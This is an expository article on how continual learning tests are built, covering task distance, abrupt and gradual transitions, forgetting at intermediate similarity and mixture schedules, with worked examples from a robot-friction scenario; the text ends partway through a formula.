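# Abrupt and gradual task changes in continual learning tests: how the sequences are built and what they show about a learner

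## What a continual learning test is, and what its designer can vary

A continual learning test trains a system on material that changes over time and measures how well the system learns the new material and retains the old. For example, a robot learning to walk might practise for 30 days on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, then switch on day 31 to ice with a coefficient of 0.05. In a gradual version of this test, the coefficient also starts at 0.8 but falls by 0.025 each day, reaching the same 0.05 on day 31. By then, the robot in the gradual test has practised on floors nearly as slippery as the ice, but it last walked on a fully dry floor a month ago. The robot in the abrupt test walked on a dry floor the day before and has never walked on ice. If the two robots then perform differently, on the ice or back on a dry floor, the difference may be due entirely to how the floor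 changed rather than to the learning method.

Researchers run both abrupt and gradual tests in simulation. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards and abruptly changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million time steps. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, trained an agent to move through four rooms while the simulator sometimes replaced its chosen action with another, as if it had slipped. The probability of a slip follows a noisy sine wave, so it drifts up and down.

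Such tests are partly of practical interest. Developers usually train a network, freeze it and release it. According to Dohare and colleagues, when a lot of new data has accumulated, developers commonly discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. A network that could keep learning would save most of that money.

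### How new training damages old skills

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

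$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. Each step uses only the examples in the current batch, so it can undo what the network learned from earlier ones.

Suppose the robot's gait depends on a single weight $w$, its stride in decimetres, and the best stride is 5 on the dry floor and 2 on ice. The loss is $(w-5)^2$ on the dry floor and $(w-2)^2$ on ice. A robot fully trained on the dry floor has $w = 5$. With a learning rate of 0.1, three steps of training on ice take the stride to 4.4, then 3.92, then about 3.54. The loss on the dry floor rises from zero to 0.36, 1.17 and 2.14. After enough training on ice, the stride settles at 2 and the dry-floor loss at 9.

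Real networks have far more than one weight, so two tasks need not interfere this badly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that many different settings of a large network perform equally well on a task, so a good solution to the new task is likely to lie close to the solution for the old one. But plain gradient descent has no mechanism for finding that nearby solution. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain that the network usually has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both if their examples are interleaved. They also recount that McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that the many small updates for a new task do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, contrary to a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues.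 McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much more severe than forgetting in people.

*Interference* is the damage that learning one thing does to performance on another. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define it exactly for a single learning step, using the dot product of the loss gradients on two examples (the gradients are multiplied weight by weight and the results added up). A positive dot product means that learning one example also improves performance on the other, which they call transfer, and a negative one means interference. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks. If the old and new tasks' losses have gradients $g_{old}$ and $g_{new}$, a small step on the new task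 with learning rate $\eta$ changes the old task's loss by about $-\eta\, g_{old} \cdot g_{new}$, so the old task's loss rises when the dot product is negative.

This is only a first-order approximation, and the stride example shows where it fails. At $w = 5$ the dry-floor gradient is exactly zero, so the formula predicts no damage from the first step on ice. The 0.36 comes entirely from the curvature, which the formula omits. From the second step on, the two gradients point in opposite directions.

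### Streams, tasks and the trade-off between keeping and learning

The *stream* is the ordered sequence of data or experience that a learner receives. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the sequence that actually occurred, not for the distribution it came from, because the learner encounters only that one order. A *task* is a stretch of the stream, or a data source behind it, that the researcher treats as one problem to be learned. In the overnight test the tasks are obvious. In the month-long test each day could count as a task, or each week, or the researcher could leave the month undivided. The *task cut* is the placement of these boundaries, which the stream alone does not determine.

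*Forgetting* is the fall in performance on an earlier task after later training. *Plasticity* is the ability to learn new material. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines *stability* as the ability to maintain performance on old tasks while learning new ones. Plasticity and stability conflict because both depend on the same weights, a problem called the stability–plasticity dilemma. For example, a robot whose stride is fixed at 5 keeps its dry-floor gait but never learns to cross ice, while one whose stride can change freely loses that gait. The survey adds *scalability*, the ability to learn many tasks with limited resources, since a learner with unlimited memory and computing time could avoid much of the dilemma by retraining on everything.

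Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting. A network trained on a long series of tasks may become worse at learning the next one, whether or not it is ever tested on the earlier ones. Forgetting is not always a fault. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, distinguish changes that add something new to learn and leave the old answers valid from changes that make the old answers wrong. Learning to read the digits 2 and 3 after 0 and 1 is an example of the first kind. The icy floor is an example of the second kind if the robot cannot sense friction, because the same posture then calls for a different movement than it did the day before.

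### The families of methods

Plain fine-tuning continues training with ordinary gradient steps on whatever data arrives. It has no protection against interference, and researchers mostly use it as a baseline for other methods.

Replay stores some examples from earlier in the stream and mixes them into later training, so each step lowers the loss on old and new material together. Riemer and colleagues choose which examples to store by a rule that gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory. Replay uses storage and computing time, and a designer normally caps the size of the memory.

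Consolidation slows or anchors changes to weights so that earlier learning survives. The standard example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task B:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(\theta_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(\theta_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

The bracket has one term for each weight in the network, which pulls the weight $\theta_i$ back toward $a_i$, its value at the end of the old task A. The strength of the pull depends on $F_i$, which estimates how much that weight matters to task A, and on $\lambda$, which sets how much the old task counts overall. In the stride example, the weight settles at $(2 + 5\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$, which is 2 with no penalty, 3.5 when $\lambda$ is 1, and near 5 when $\lambda$ is very large. The method can only find a compromise when there is one weight, but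 in a network with millions it can hold the important weights close to their old values and let the rest move.

Resetting is meant to counter lost plasticity. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, repeatedly picks a tiny share of the network's least-used units and gives them new random weights, like those used at the start of training. Other researchers reset the last few layers.

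Only some of these methods require information about when the task changes. EWC in its original form computes the stiffnesses at each task switch, which is easy in the overnight test, but the month-long test has no obvious moment for it. Chua and colleagues therefore use another kind of consolidation that needs no marked switch. It links each weight to a chain of slower-moving copies that continually pull it back.

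### When the learner is an agent

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent perceives a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward* and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. For the simulated ant, an action is a set of torques at its eight joints, and the reward rises with the distance it moves forwards and falls with the force it uses.

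The *environment distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the agent's world produces situations, outcomes and rewards at a given time. When a robot walks onto ice, this distribution changes, because the same push with the leg now usually leads to a different next state. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022) define a task for an agent as a world in which these probabilities stay fixed. Agents are more complicated to test than classifiers because an agent's own behaviour partly determines what data it gets. For example, a robot that keeps falling over at the start line collects a lot of data about falling, whatever the floor is like.

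### Four settings

A designer can separately set how different the tasks are, how quickly one changes to the next, how long each lasts, and whether earlier tasks return.

*Task distance* is how much two tasks differ under a stated measure. For the floors, the measure could be the difference in friction, which is 0.75 between dry and ice. For datasets, it is usually a distance between probability distributions. Cossu and colleagues use the term "severity" for the discrepancy between the data before and after a change. A single number can be misleading. If each day of the month-long test counts as a task, neighbouring tasks differ by only 0.025, but the first and last differ as much as in the overnight test. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, measure the distance between neighbouring tasks and the distance between tasks further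 apart as two separate properties of a stream.

*Transition width* is how many steps or batches the change takes. A change in one step is an *abrupt transition*, and anything wider is gradual. In a gradual transition, either old and new tasks both appear for a while as the share of the new one rises, or the task itself moves through intermediate versions, as the floor does in the month-long test. Khetarpal and colleagues define the contrast mathematically. A piecewise world keeps one set of rules for an interval and then swaps it for another. In a smoothly changing world, the rules at times $t$ and $t'$ differ by at most $C|t - t'|$, where $C$ is a constant. For the friction in the month-long test, $C$ is 0.025 per day.

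The *task duration* is how long the learner stays on one task before the next change. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, write it as $N_k$, the number of time steps in task $k$. Designers choose very different durations even for versions of the same test, such as *Slippery Ant*, the changing-friction task that Dohare and colleagues used. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version with a new friction value every 2 million steps, and *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) describes one with a new value every 20 million, in runs of 400 million. Both versions fix the duration but draw the friction value at random between 0.02 and 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so a draw below 0.2 is as likely as a draw above it. The distance between consecutive tasks is therefore left to chance, and can range from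 almost no change in friction to a hundredfold change.

A designer can also vary whether old tasks return. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives a taxi and meets the morning rush, the lunch hour and the evening rush every day. If it forgot the morning rush by noon, it would have to relearn it the next day. In many standard tests of image classifiers, each class appears in only one task. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) calls this unrealistic for many applications, because continuous streams are bound to repeat some information. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes generators that build streams with an adjustable amount of repetition. Whether tasks return affects how useful it is to remember them. As Lanzillotta and colleagues put it, aiming to do well on every past task in effect assumes that future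 tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones.

Van de Ven and colleagues make a related distinction between the task set, which describes what changes in the data, and the schedule, which describes how it changes over time. Task distance belongs to the task set, and the other three settings belong to the schedule. On a fixed budget, the settings also constrain one another. The two icy-floor tests start and end on the same floors, and the dry floor doesn't return in either. The transition takes one night in one test and thirty days in the other, which also changes the task duration. In the overnight test, the robot gets thirty days on one dry floor, while in the month-long test it gets a single day on each floor until it reaches the ice.

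### Why most tests switch abruptly

A typical test trains a network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, starting with 0s and 1s, then 2s and 3s, and so on up to 8s and 9s. Each switch happens between one batch and the next, and the experimenter knows exactly where it falls. Korte and colleagues reviewed fourteen widely used benchmarks or benchmark families, a selection they call illustrative. In their table, eight change abruptly, all with marked boundaries, two drift gradually, and one mixes both. The remaining three either fit neither label or leave the type of change unspecified. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, say that research on plasticity also tends to use abrupt changes, and cite tests that reassign labels or shuffle pixels at random from one task to the next.

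Test designers use abrupt task changes largely because they are convenient. Anyone can easily turn an existing labelled dataset into a sequence of tasks, and other groups can repeat the procedure and compare results. Abrupt changes also make forgetting easier to measure. Researchers compare a learner's performance on a task just after it finished training on that task with its performance on the same task later, so they need a boundary that marks when the training ended. Designers sometimes add boundaries even to data that change gradually on their own. CLEAR, a benchmark of internet photographs uploaded between 2004 and 2014, follows the slow change in how things look, but its protocol divides the years into buckets with known training boundaries, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes.

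Marked, abrupt switches give the experimenter control, and Korte and colleagues credit benchmarks that use them with much of what the field reliably knows about forgetting. Their criticism is that benchmarks that differ in the speed of change also tend to differ in whether they present material in blocks the learner can revisit or in a single pass. None of the benchmarks they reviewed varies one of these while holding the other fixed on the same stream, so a difference in results between an abrupt benchmark and a gradual one cannot be attributed to the abruptness.

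## Setting how different successive tasks are

A designer can test how task distance affects a learner by keeping the schedule the same and repeating a test with pairs of tasks that are closer together or further apart. In most of the tests below, a network learns one task and then switches abruptly to another. The tasks can differ in their inputs, in the right answers, or in both. If the robot gets a new camera, every floor looks different, but the best stride on each floor stays the same. If it walks onto ice that looks exactly like the dry floor, only the best stride changes. Changing the right answers usually damages old skills more than changing the inputs, at least in networks simple enough to analyse exactly.

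### Building pairs of tasks

In Permuted MNIST, which dates from 2013, the designer creates a new task by applying the same random rearrangement of the 784 pixel positions to every image. The labels stay the same. In *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, Hiratani (2024) adjusted how much the tasks differ by moving only some of the pixels. Rotating the images disrupts them less, because neighbouring pixels stay neighbours, and the angle sets how much the tasks differ. But the angle can also change the kind of difference. At 180 degrees, a 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, so the new task contradicts the old one.

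Relabelling changes the correct answers but keeps the same images. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) gives the example of sorting digits into odd and even, then sorting the same digits into those up to 4 and those above 4. The designer controls how different the tasks are by choosing what share of the answers change.

Designers can also group existing classes by how related they are. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and followed one pair of animals or vehicles with either a similar pair or a dissimilar one. They built another test from CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into twenty superclasses. The network names the superclass, so the labels stay the same while the pictures change, for example from dolphins to whales for "aquatic mammals".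 In both tests, people judge which classes are alike. The usual random split of CIFAR-100 does not use even that judgement, and Korte and colleagues point out that it gives no indication of how closely the classes in a task resemble one another.

Computer-generated images give the designer more control. *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that can draw an almost unlimited number of shapes. For each shape, the program picks a number of corners, spaces them evenly around a circle, shifts each one at random and joins them with straight or curved lines. Each task is to tell a set of new shapes apart. Every shape appears in all combinations of size, orientation and position, and these variations can stay the same from task to task, so the designer knows exactly what carries over. The range of corner numbers and the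 size of the random shifts affect how alike the shapes are, though no single setting fixes the similarity of two tasks. Although the shapes are simple, the performance of all the main types of method fell over hundreds of tasks.

Tests in which one network learns to imitate another give the most exact control over how different successive tasks are. A "teacher" network with fixed weights supplies the right answer to any input, and a "student" network learns to imitate it. The inputs are random numbers instead of pictures, and they come from the same distribution throughout. Each new task uses a teacher with different weights, and the designer can choose precisely how different. Korte and colleagues move their teacher's 1,474 weights together along a path, and each task is a point on that path.

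### Measuring the distance

A researcher can measure how far apart two tasks are by computing the Wasserstein distance between their data distributions. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If every floor the robot walks on has a friction of 0.8 in the first task and 0.05 in the second, the distance is 0.75. If half of the floors in the second task still have a friction of 0.8, only half of the probability has to move, and the distance is 0.375.

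Another approach compares the functions the learner has to acquire. In a teacher-student setup, this means measuring how similar the two teachers' weights are. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) uses the squared gap between the best weights for each task. For the robot whose best stride is 5 on the dry floor and 2 on ice, the squared gap is 9.

Researchers can also compare two tasks by their effects on the learner, using the gradients of each task or the activity that old and new examples produce in the network's hidden layers. A related measure, the overlap of neural tangent kernels, estimates how much a training step on one example changes the output on another.

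These measures can disagree. Relabelling doesn't change the distribution of images, so the Wasserstein distance between the images is zero, even though the functions from images to labels may have nothing in common. Shuffling all the pixels changes the distribution of images a lot, but a network whose input layer ignores pixel positions can tell the digits apart as easily as before. Measures taken inside the learner also depend on what it has learned so far. In the robot example, the similarity between the gradients for the dry floor and the ice changes sign twice as the stride changes, although the tasks stay the same. Both gradients shorten the stride when it is longer than 5, one shortens it and the other lengthens it between 5 and 2, and both lengthen it below 2.

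*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated circuits that learn by adjusting their resistances. It computes how similar two tasks' gradients are at several points during training on the old task, and treats this similarity as a local sign of conflict rather than a full theory of forgetting.

The training method can also change how different tasks effectively are. Hiratani analysed random gating, which switches off a different random set of inputs for each task. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs stays on, gating multiplies the similarity of two tasks' input features by $\alpha$. For example, if a designer sets that similarity to 0.8 and the method keeps half of the inputs on, the effective similarity is 0.4.

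### Why forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity

Ramasesh and colleagues ran into this problem when similarity between tasks seemed to reduce forgetting in one of their tests and increase it in another. In the first, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, and then learned a new pair of classes. It forgot less when the new pair was also objects than when it was animals. In the second, a network learned four classes, two of animals and two of objects, and then trained on a new pair of objects. It forgot the old object classes more than the old animal classes.

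They attribute the conflict to what the network had learned before the switch. Learning only to separate ships from trucks doesn't require a network to represent animals differently from objects, so new pairs of either kind produce similar activity in its hidden layers. A network that has already learned to separate animals from objects represents them differently, so training it on new objects has little effect on what it learned about animals.

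They also give a formula for a simplified network whose hidden features freeze after the old task, so that only the last layer keeps learning. This is a reasonable simplification for their networks, because most of the forgetting came from the layers nearest the output. When they reset those layers to their values from before the switch, much of the accuracy on the old task came back. In the simplified network, each training step changes the output $f$ for an old example $x$ by

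$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where $x'$ runs over the new task's examples, $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how much the hidden features of the two examples overlap, and the last factor measures how wrong the network still is on $x'$. If the new examples share no features with the old ones, every $\Theta$ is zero and the old outputs stay put. If the new task is the same as the old one, the overlap is large but the network already answers correctly, so there is little error to drive a change. Forgetting needs both overlap and error, which tasks of intermediate similarity can supply.

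To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on two animals or two objects, then on a blend of the old task and a dissimilar one:

$$x = \lambda x_{new} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{old}, \qquad y = \lambda y_{new} + (1-\lambda)\, y_{old}$$

The images and the labels blend in the same proportion. The switch is still abrupt, and $\lambda$ only sets how different the new task is from the old one. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of $\lambda$. In another run, the old task included a third category of images from classes in neither task, which encourages the network to represent unfamiliar images differently. The network then forgot less, even though it had to learn the same pair of classes next.

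The CIFAR-100 test gave a similar pattern. The network learned six superclasses, three of animals and three of objects. Ramasesh and colleagues then replaced the foxes and porcupines among the "medium mammals" with possums and raccoons, and the hamsters and mice among the "small mammals" with shrews and squirrels. Among the four unchanged superclasses, performance fell most on "large carnivores", which consisted of bears and leopards.

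Lee and colleagues reproduced the peak using tasks whose similarity they could set exactly. Each of their teachers had one hidden unit, and the similarity $V$ was the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights, from 0 for unrelated teachers to 1 for identical ones. The student had two hidden units, enough to imitate both teachers. After a million training steps, the student switched to the new task, keeping its input weights but using a separate set of output weights, or "head".

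Forgetting was strongest at intermediate values of $V$. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can easily give each of two unrelated teachers its own hidden unit, but has trouble separating teachers that partly overlap. With unrelated teachers, the old task's error stayed flat for a while and then rose a little. With identical teachers, it rose quickly at first, then recovered and settled at a low level. The early rise probably occurs because the new head starts untrained and disturbs the shared weights as it learns. Ramasesh and colleagues found that their networks forgot less if the new head was trained alone for a few passes through the data before the rest of the network was trained with it.

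The same experiment measured how well the student learned the new task. Students with similar teachers learned faster at first, but in the long run only students whose two teachers were nearly unrelated reached a very low error. The others stopped improving before that point, although a student starting from random weights would have learned the new teacher without trouble. Similarity therefore appears to help new learning in a short test but to hurt it in a longer one.

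### Similar inputs with different answers

A single similarity score does not distinguish the new camera from the ice, but Hiratani's linear model does. Each example starts from a short list of hidden numbers $s$, which might describe the floor's true properties. The matrix $A$ turns these numbers into the input, $x = A s$, and the matrix $B$ turns them into the right answer, $y = B s$. The old and new tasks each have their own $A$ and $B$. *Feature similarity* $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the old and new $A$, and *readout similarity* $\rho_b$ is the correlation between the old and new $B$. The learner is a single matrix of weights that turns inputs into answers. In simulations, Hiratani used 30 hidden numbers, 3,000 inputs and 10 outputs.

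On this scale, an untrained network has an average error of 1 on either task. *Transfer* is how far learning the old task lowers the error on the new task before any training on it. *Retention* is how far the error on the old task is still below the untrained level after the network has learned both. When there are many more inputs than hidden numbers, Hiratani shows that

$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a), \qquad \text{retention} = 1 - \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

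These formulas give the following values:

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last row shows the harmful combination, in which familiar inputs now require unrelated answers. A network that has learned the old task responds more strongly to an input the more it resembles the old ones. Unfamiliar inputs produce almost no output, so the error on the new task stays at the untrained level of 1. Familiar inputs produce the old answer at full strength. The absence of the right answer adds 1 to the error, and the presence of an unrelated answer adds another 1. The total error of 2 corresponds to a transfer of −1.

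Forgetting works the same way in reverse. Training on the new task changes the network's response only to inputs that resemble the new task's inputs. For old inputs, this training shrinks the old answer to $1 - \rho_a^2$ of its strength and adds the new answer at strength $\rho_a$. Nothing changes if the features are unrelated, but if they are identical, the new answer completely replaces the old one, which does no harm if the two answers agree. With identical features, both formulas reduce to $2\rho_b - 1$, so the network ends up worse than an untrained one on both counts whenever the readout similarity $\rho_b$ is below one half.

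The model also shows that the peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity is small. With identical readouts, forgetting is $\rho_a^2(1-\rho_a)^2$, which is greatest at a feature similarity of 0.5, where it is only about 6% of the untrained error. With mismatched readouts, forgetting can reach 200% of the untrained error. The peak occurs only when the readout similarity is above about 0.94. Below that, forgetting always increases with feature similarity.

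Hiratani checked the predictions on MNIST with a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units. The network had to output ten numbers that a matrix produced from the digit's four-bit binary code, rather than name the digit. Shuffling some of the pixels lowered the feature similarity, and redrawing some of the matrix entries lowered the readout similarity. Transfer and retention were both below zero when the pixels were unchanged and the matrix was completely redrawn. When the pixels were shuffled and the matrix was unchanged, retention was high and transfer was zero. Retention dipped at intermediate feature similarity after 10 epochs on the new task. After 100 epochs the dip was gone, but the difference between changing features and changing readouts remained.

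Permuted MNIST is therefore a mild kind of change, as Hiratani notes, and a method that does well on it may fail when familiar inputs need new answers. The linear model gives a reason to expect this of EWC, a consolidation method that anchors each weight separately according to its importance. In that model, a penalty that also accounts for how weights act together keeps retention near 1 at any readout similarity, unless the features are almost identical. EWC's protection is much more sensitive to task similarity. On MNIST, though, EWC performed nearly as well as a fuller version of the penalty, probably because few hidden units are active at once.

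Lee and colleagues also varied readout similarity, in much wider networks, and found a different pattern. Right after the switch, forgetting was faster when the readouts were more similar. When they held the sum of the two similarities constant, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. The results probably differ because of the output layer. Lee's student network has a separate head for each task, so it can produce different outputs for the same input, whereas Hiratani's network has to use the same outputs for both tasks. A robot that can't tell ice from dry floor has the same constraint, since it can't choose a different response for each surface.

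Korte and colleagues' 2026 experiments support this reading. They used a student with a single set of outputs and changed only one layer of the teacher's weights at a time. Changes to the teacher's output weights caused more forgetting than changes to its input or middle weights. In a separate run, the student's final error across all the tasks was higher when the teacher moved further along its path. Both experiments used long series of tasks and training without protection against forgetting, so they do not isolate the effect of a single switch.

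### Unrelated tasks and opposed tasks

"Dissimilar" can mean unrelated or opposed. The tests by Ramasesh and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues range from identical tasks to unrelated ones. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* instead ranges from an identical task to a fully reversed one. Forgetting was absent or slightly negative when the tasks were identical, since the extra training kept improving the old task. It was much smaller at the halfway point than at full reversal, with no peak in the middle. This pattern is compatible with the earlier tests, because an unrelated task can leave old learning intact, while a reversed task uses the same inputs and requires the opposite answers.

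Dissimilar tasks can interfere even when the model's weights don't change. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies models that learn a task from examples in their input. The researchers controlled how similar the tasks were by varying the angle between the weight vectors that define them. Examples from earlier tasks reduced the error on the current task when the angle was small and increased it when the angle was large.

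Cao and colleagues derived upper limits on forgetting, rather than averages, for a learner that sees each example once. They assumed that each task's loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. In their formulas, a larger gap between the tasks' best weights never lowers the limit. They acknowledge that such a limit can't show the peak at intermediate similarity, because it caps forgetting without predicting how much will occur. For the stride example, their measure of forgetting after long training on ice is 9, and the limit is 18.

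Their limits also depend on the order of the tasks. For the more steeply curved of the two classes of loss they study, spacing similar tasks apart gives a lower limit when each task has enough data, but putting them together gives a lower one when there is less data.

### Similarity when the learner is an agent

There is much less evidence for agents. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted publicly in 2026, tested agents that find their way across a map. The maps are Voronoi diagrams, which divide a plane into cells around a set of points, and the agent walks along the borders between cells. It learns a table of the reward to expect from each move at each junction. Graham trained each agent for 2,500 episodes on one map, then for another 2,500 on a version with some of the points shifted, and counted how many more or fewer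 steps it then needed to cross the original map. She ran 100 trials at each of three sizes, with 3, 5 or 15 movable points and ten levels of shift.

Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own. The step counts before and after training on the new map differed by up to about 7,000. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar maps, fell by about half as the maps became less alike, and then rose again, so it was lowest, rather than highest, at intermediate similarity. The largest size showed no clear pattern. Few maps were at the extremes of the similarity scale, so the averages there are unreliable.

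The distance measure is part of the difficulty. Graham averaged a Wasserstein distance between the areas of the cells with a measure of how far the junctions had moved. But the agent counts only steps, so only the connections between junctions matter, not lengths or areas. Shifting the points can stretch a map without changing any connections, and even a small shift can change which junctions are connected. Graham would have preferred to count the changed connections directly, but that required too much computation.

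The score is also very noisy. During the final test, the agent picked its moves partly at random, favouring those with higher expected reward. With Graham's settings, an agent 20 steps from the goal that had learned the correct values would step towards the goal only about 1.3 times as often as away from it, so it could wander for a long time on a map it knew perfectly. The score also ignores the sign of the difference, so a lucky short crossing after the new training counts as forgetting just as a long one does. The test could therefore have missed even a sizeable effect of similarity.

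## Setting how fast one task gives way to the next

A designer can make the change between two tasks gradual in two ways. The month-long floor test uses a *gradual transition by interpolation*, in which the floor itself changes, so on day 16 the robot walks on a friction of 0.425. In a *gradual transition by mixing*, the designer would keep only the dry floor and the ice and pick one at random each morning, raising the chance of ice by one thirtieth a day. On day 16 the robot would have an even chance of either floor, and it would never walk on a friction of 0.425.

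### Mixtures, hard switches and blurry boundaries

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, write a stream of $K$ tasks as a mixture whose proportions change over time:

$$D(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(t)\, D_k$$

The DRIFT benchmark draws the batch at step $t$ from the mixture $D(t) = \sum_k a_k(t) D_k$, where $D_k$ is the data distribution of task $k$ and the weights $a_k(t)$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. DRIFT tests networks that classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, but the formula fits any kind of data. The designer sets the schedule by choosing how the weights change over time. In a hard switch, one task has a weight of 1 until a given batch, and the next task has a weight of 1 from then on.

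To blur a boundary briefly, Sun and colleagues pool the last five batches of the old task with the first five of the new one and spread the pool evenly over the same ten batches. The new task's share of each batch therefore jumps from zero to about a half, stays there for ten batches, and then jumps to one.

Another test with "blurry" boundaries is i-Blurry, from *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021). Some of its classes are disjoint, meaning that they appear in only one task. The rest are blurry, meaning that they appear in every task but each is common in only one. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) gives a rule for dividing a blurry class's images among the tasks. If there are $T$ tasks and the class has $n$ training images, $M$ go to each task where it is rare, and the remaining $n - (T-1)M$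 go to the task where it is common. With ten tasks and $M = 10$, a class with 500 images would have 410 in one task and 10 in each of the others.

*Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2023) objected that i-Blurry introduces the same number of new classes in every task, which rarely happens in real data. Their Si-Blurry assigns classes to tasks at random, so the number varies. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) explains that the designer then takes a fixed proportion of the images from the blurry classes and shuffles them across all the tasks. A task may therefore have only a few images of some class.

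Both designs keep some old classes present throughout the stream, but the class proportions still change from one batch to the next, so the jump is smaller but no slower. The simplest example is Sun and colleagues' "global mixing", which scatters a share $p$ of every task's examples over the whole stream. If the scattered examples are spread evenly and have distribution $\bar{D}$, the data distribution at a task switch changes from $(1-p)D_k + p\bar{D}$ to $(1-p)D_{k+1} + p\bar{D}$, a difference of $(1-p)(D_{k+1} - D_k)$. With $p$ at 30%, the jump is 70% of its original size and just as sudden. A method that does well on such a stream has handled a smaller distance between tasks, with some replay built into the stream, so its success is not evidence about how it handles gradual change.

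### A linear ramp

The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) describes a stream that does change slowly. It uses the same five pairs of MNIST digits as the usual abrupt test, over 10,000 steps of 128 images each. The weight of pair $c$ at step $t$ is

$$a_c(t) = \begin{cases} x/1000 & 0 < x \le 1000 \\ 1 & 1000 < x \le 2000 \\ (3000 - x)/1000 & 2000 < x \le 3000 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

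where $x = (t - 500 - 2000(c-2)) \bmod 10{,}000$. Each pair therefore rises for 1,000 steps, holds for 1,000 and falls for 1,000, while the next pair rises as it falls. The stream begins with 500 steps of 0s and 1s alone. At step 750, about 32 of the 128 images show a 2 or a 3, and at step 1,000 about half do. Half of all the steps belong to some transition.

The "mod 10,000" makes the schedule wrap around, so 0s and 1s return from step 8,500 and are the only digits shown in the last 500 steps. A test at the end therefore can't measure how well the network retained the first pair through the rest of the stream, because the network has just been trained on that pair again.

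For consolidation methods that rely on a marked task switch, the researchers ran the updates every 100 steps, as if a new task had started each time. They left out EWC because calculating its penalties that often would have required too much computation.

### A Gaussian schedule

Sun and colleagues' main schedule gives each task a bell-shaped curve centred on a step $\mu_k$, then divides by the sum of the curves so that the weights add up to 1:

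$$g_k(t) = e^{-(t-\mu_k)^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad a_k(t) = \frac{g_k(t)}{g_1(t) + g_2(t) + \dots + g_K(t)}$$

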